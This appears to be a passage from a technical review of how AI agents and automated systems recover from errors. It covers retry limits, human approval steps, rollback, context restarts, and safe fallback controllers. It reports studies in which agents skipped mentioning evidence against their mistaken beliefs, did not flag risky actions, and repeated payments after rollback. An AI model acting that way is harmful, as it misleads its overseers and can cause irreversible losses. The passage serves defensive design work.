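A limit on retries can be low. Suppose 90% of failed calls have a temporary cause and each retry of those calls has a 50% chance of working, while the other 10% can never work. After five failed retries, the chance that the call can never work is 78%, and after ten it is 99%. With a limit of ten, the system would give up too soon on only about one temporary fault in 1,000.

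An approval step makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it does something irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. Approval steps are recommended practice, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Rahman and colleagues found that agents rarely acknowledge the risk themselves, so other software has to decide which actions need approval.

The person reviewing a request also needs enough information to judge it. A command to delete a folder looks reasonable when the disk is full, unless the reviewer knows that the folder holds the only copy of an experiment. In 41 of the 95 runs, an agent received evidence against its mistaken belief but never mentioned it. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little.

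### What rollback cannot undo

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's context and files, and *rollback* means returning to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that rolling back the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake after a rollback. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

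Even when rollback could work, someone has to pick a checkpoint from before the error. In the runs built on question-answering tasks, the median distance from the error to its visible effect was about two thirds of the run. In a 100-step run, for example, an error at step 18 might become visible at step 85, and a checkpoint from step 80 would already contain it. Tests by Rahman and colleagues showed that even the best large models have difficulty finding the right step.

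Rollback also can't change anything outside the checkpoint.

| What the agent did | After restoring its own context and files | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file in its own folder | The old version is back | Nothing |
| Renamed an account in the company chat | The account still has the wrong name | Someone renames it |
| Sent a message | The recipient still has it | The agent sends a correction, perhaps too late |
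| Paid a bill | The money is gone | The recipient agrees to a refund |

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can erase its memory of what it did afterwards, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that with current rollback software, restored agents can repeat actions they have already completed, including payments.

Ordinary payment software avoids duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring any later request with the same key. But an agent writes its request afresh each time. If it first asks to "pay invoice 118" and after a rollback asks to "send Acme the $400 we owe", keys based on the wording will differ and Acme will receive the money twice. A key based on the invoice number would prevent this, provided the agent includes the number in both requests. Another option is to hold all payments and messages until the agent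 has finished and a separate check has approved the work.

In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system. The study therefore probably overstates how much rollback would help an agent that sends emails and pays bills.

### Starting again with a clean context

Restarting a language model with an empty context removes earlier mistakes that may be influencing it. The best evidence that this helps is the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. But restarting also removes information that a programming agent, unlike the model in that experiment, may need, such as why it rejected a particular fix hours earlier.

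The agent can write a summary for its replacement, but the summary may repeat the error. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, the agents kept and reused the faulty information. If an agent wrongly believes that a colleague has received its question, its summary will probably say that it is waiting for a reply, and the new agent will keep waiting despite its clean context.

It is therefore safer to build the new context from the original instructions and a fresh look at the files and accounts. This fits the judgment that checking beliefs against the actual environment could have addressed 41 of the failures, though nobody tested such checks on these runs. The fresh look also reveals changes the first agent left behind, such as a misnamed account, which the new agent would otherwise treat as normal.

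### What unnecessary stops cost

How readily a system should stop depends on what a stop costs. Suppose a stop costs $20, a failure costs $1,000, and stopping after an alarm prevents 80% of failures. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 20 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 2.5%. If a stop costs $400, perhaps because it blocks a motorway lane, the chance has to be above 50%. At a 10% failure rate, the detector for robots is right in less than a quarter of its alarms. Stopping after an alarm that reliable would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

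A cautious fallback can also take away much of what made the capable controller useful. In the braking example, the monitor that always assumes a wet road keeps the car 27 metres further from obstacles than it needs to be on dry days. Some designs try to recover this performance. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier method, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the capable one so that the safe controller takes over less often. For the F-16, Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing near the altitude limits by giving the filter more control, but they chose to leave more control with the pilot.

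The better the main system works, the less often anyone uses its fallback, so faults in the fallback can go unnoticed. A few successful tests don't rule them out, since a fallback that fails one time in ten would still pass 14 independent tests in a row 23% of the time. Engineers can learn more by deliberately triggering the fallback under safe conditions, though this causes some extra stops.

The same problem affects people who serve as the fallback. Kröger and Brettin expect remote operators to make more errors when a long quiet period ends in a sudden emergency, although experience may help. An operator may also have to deal with several cars at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that having cars request human confirmation of their decisions had worked in smaller power cuts, but in the San Francisco blackout the requests backed up and some cars had to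 wait.
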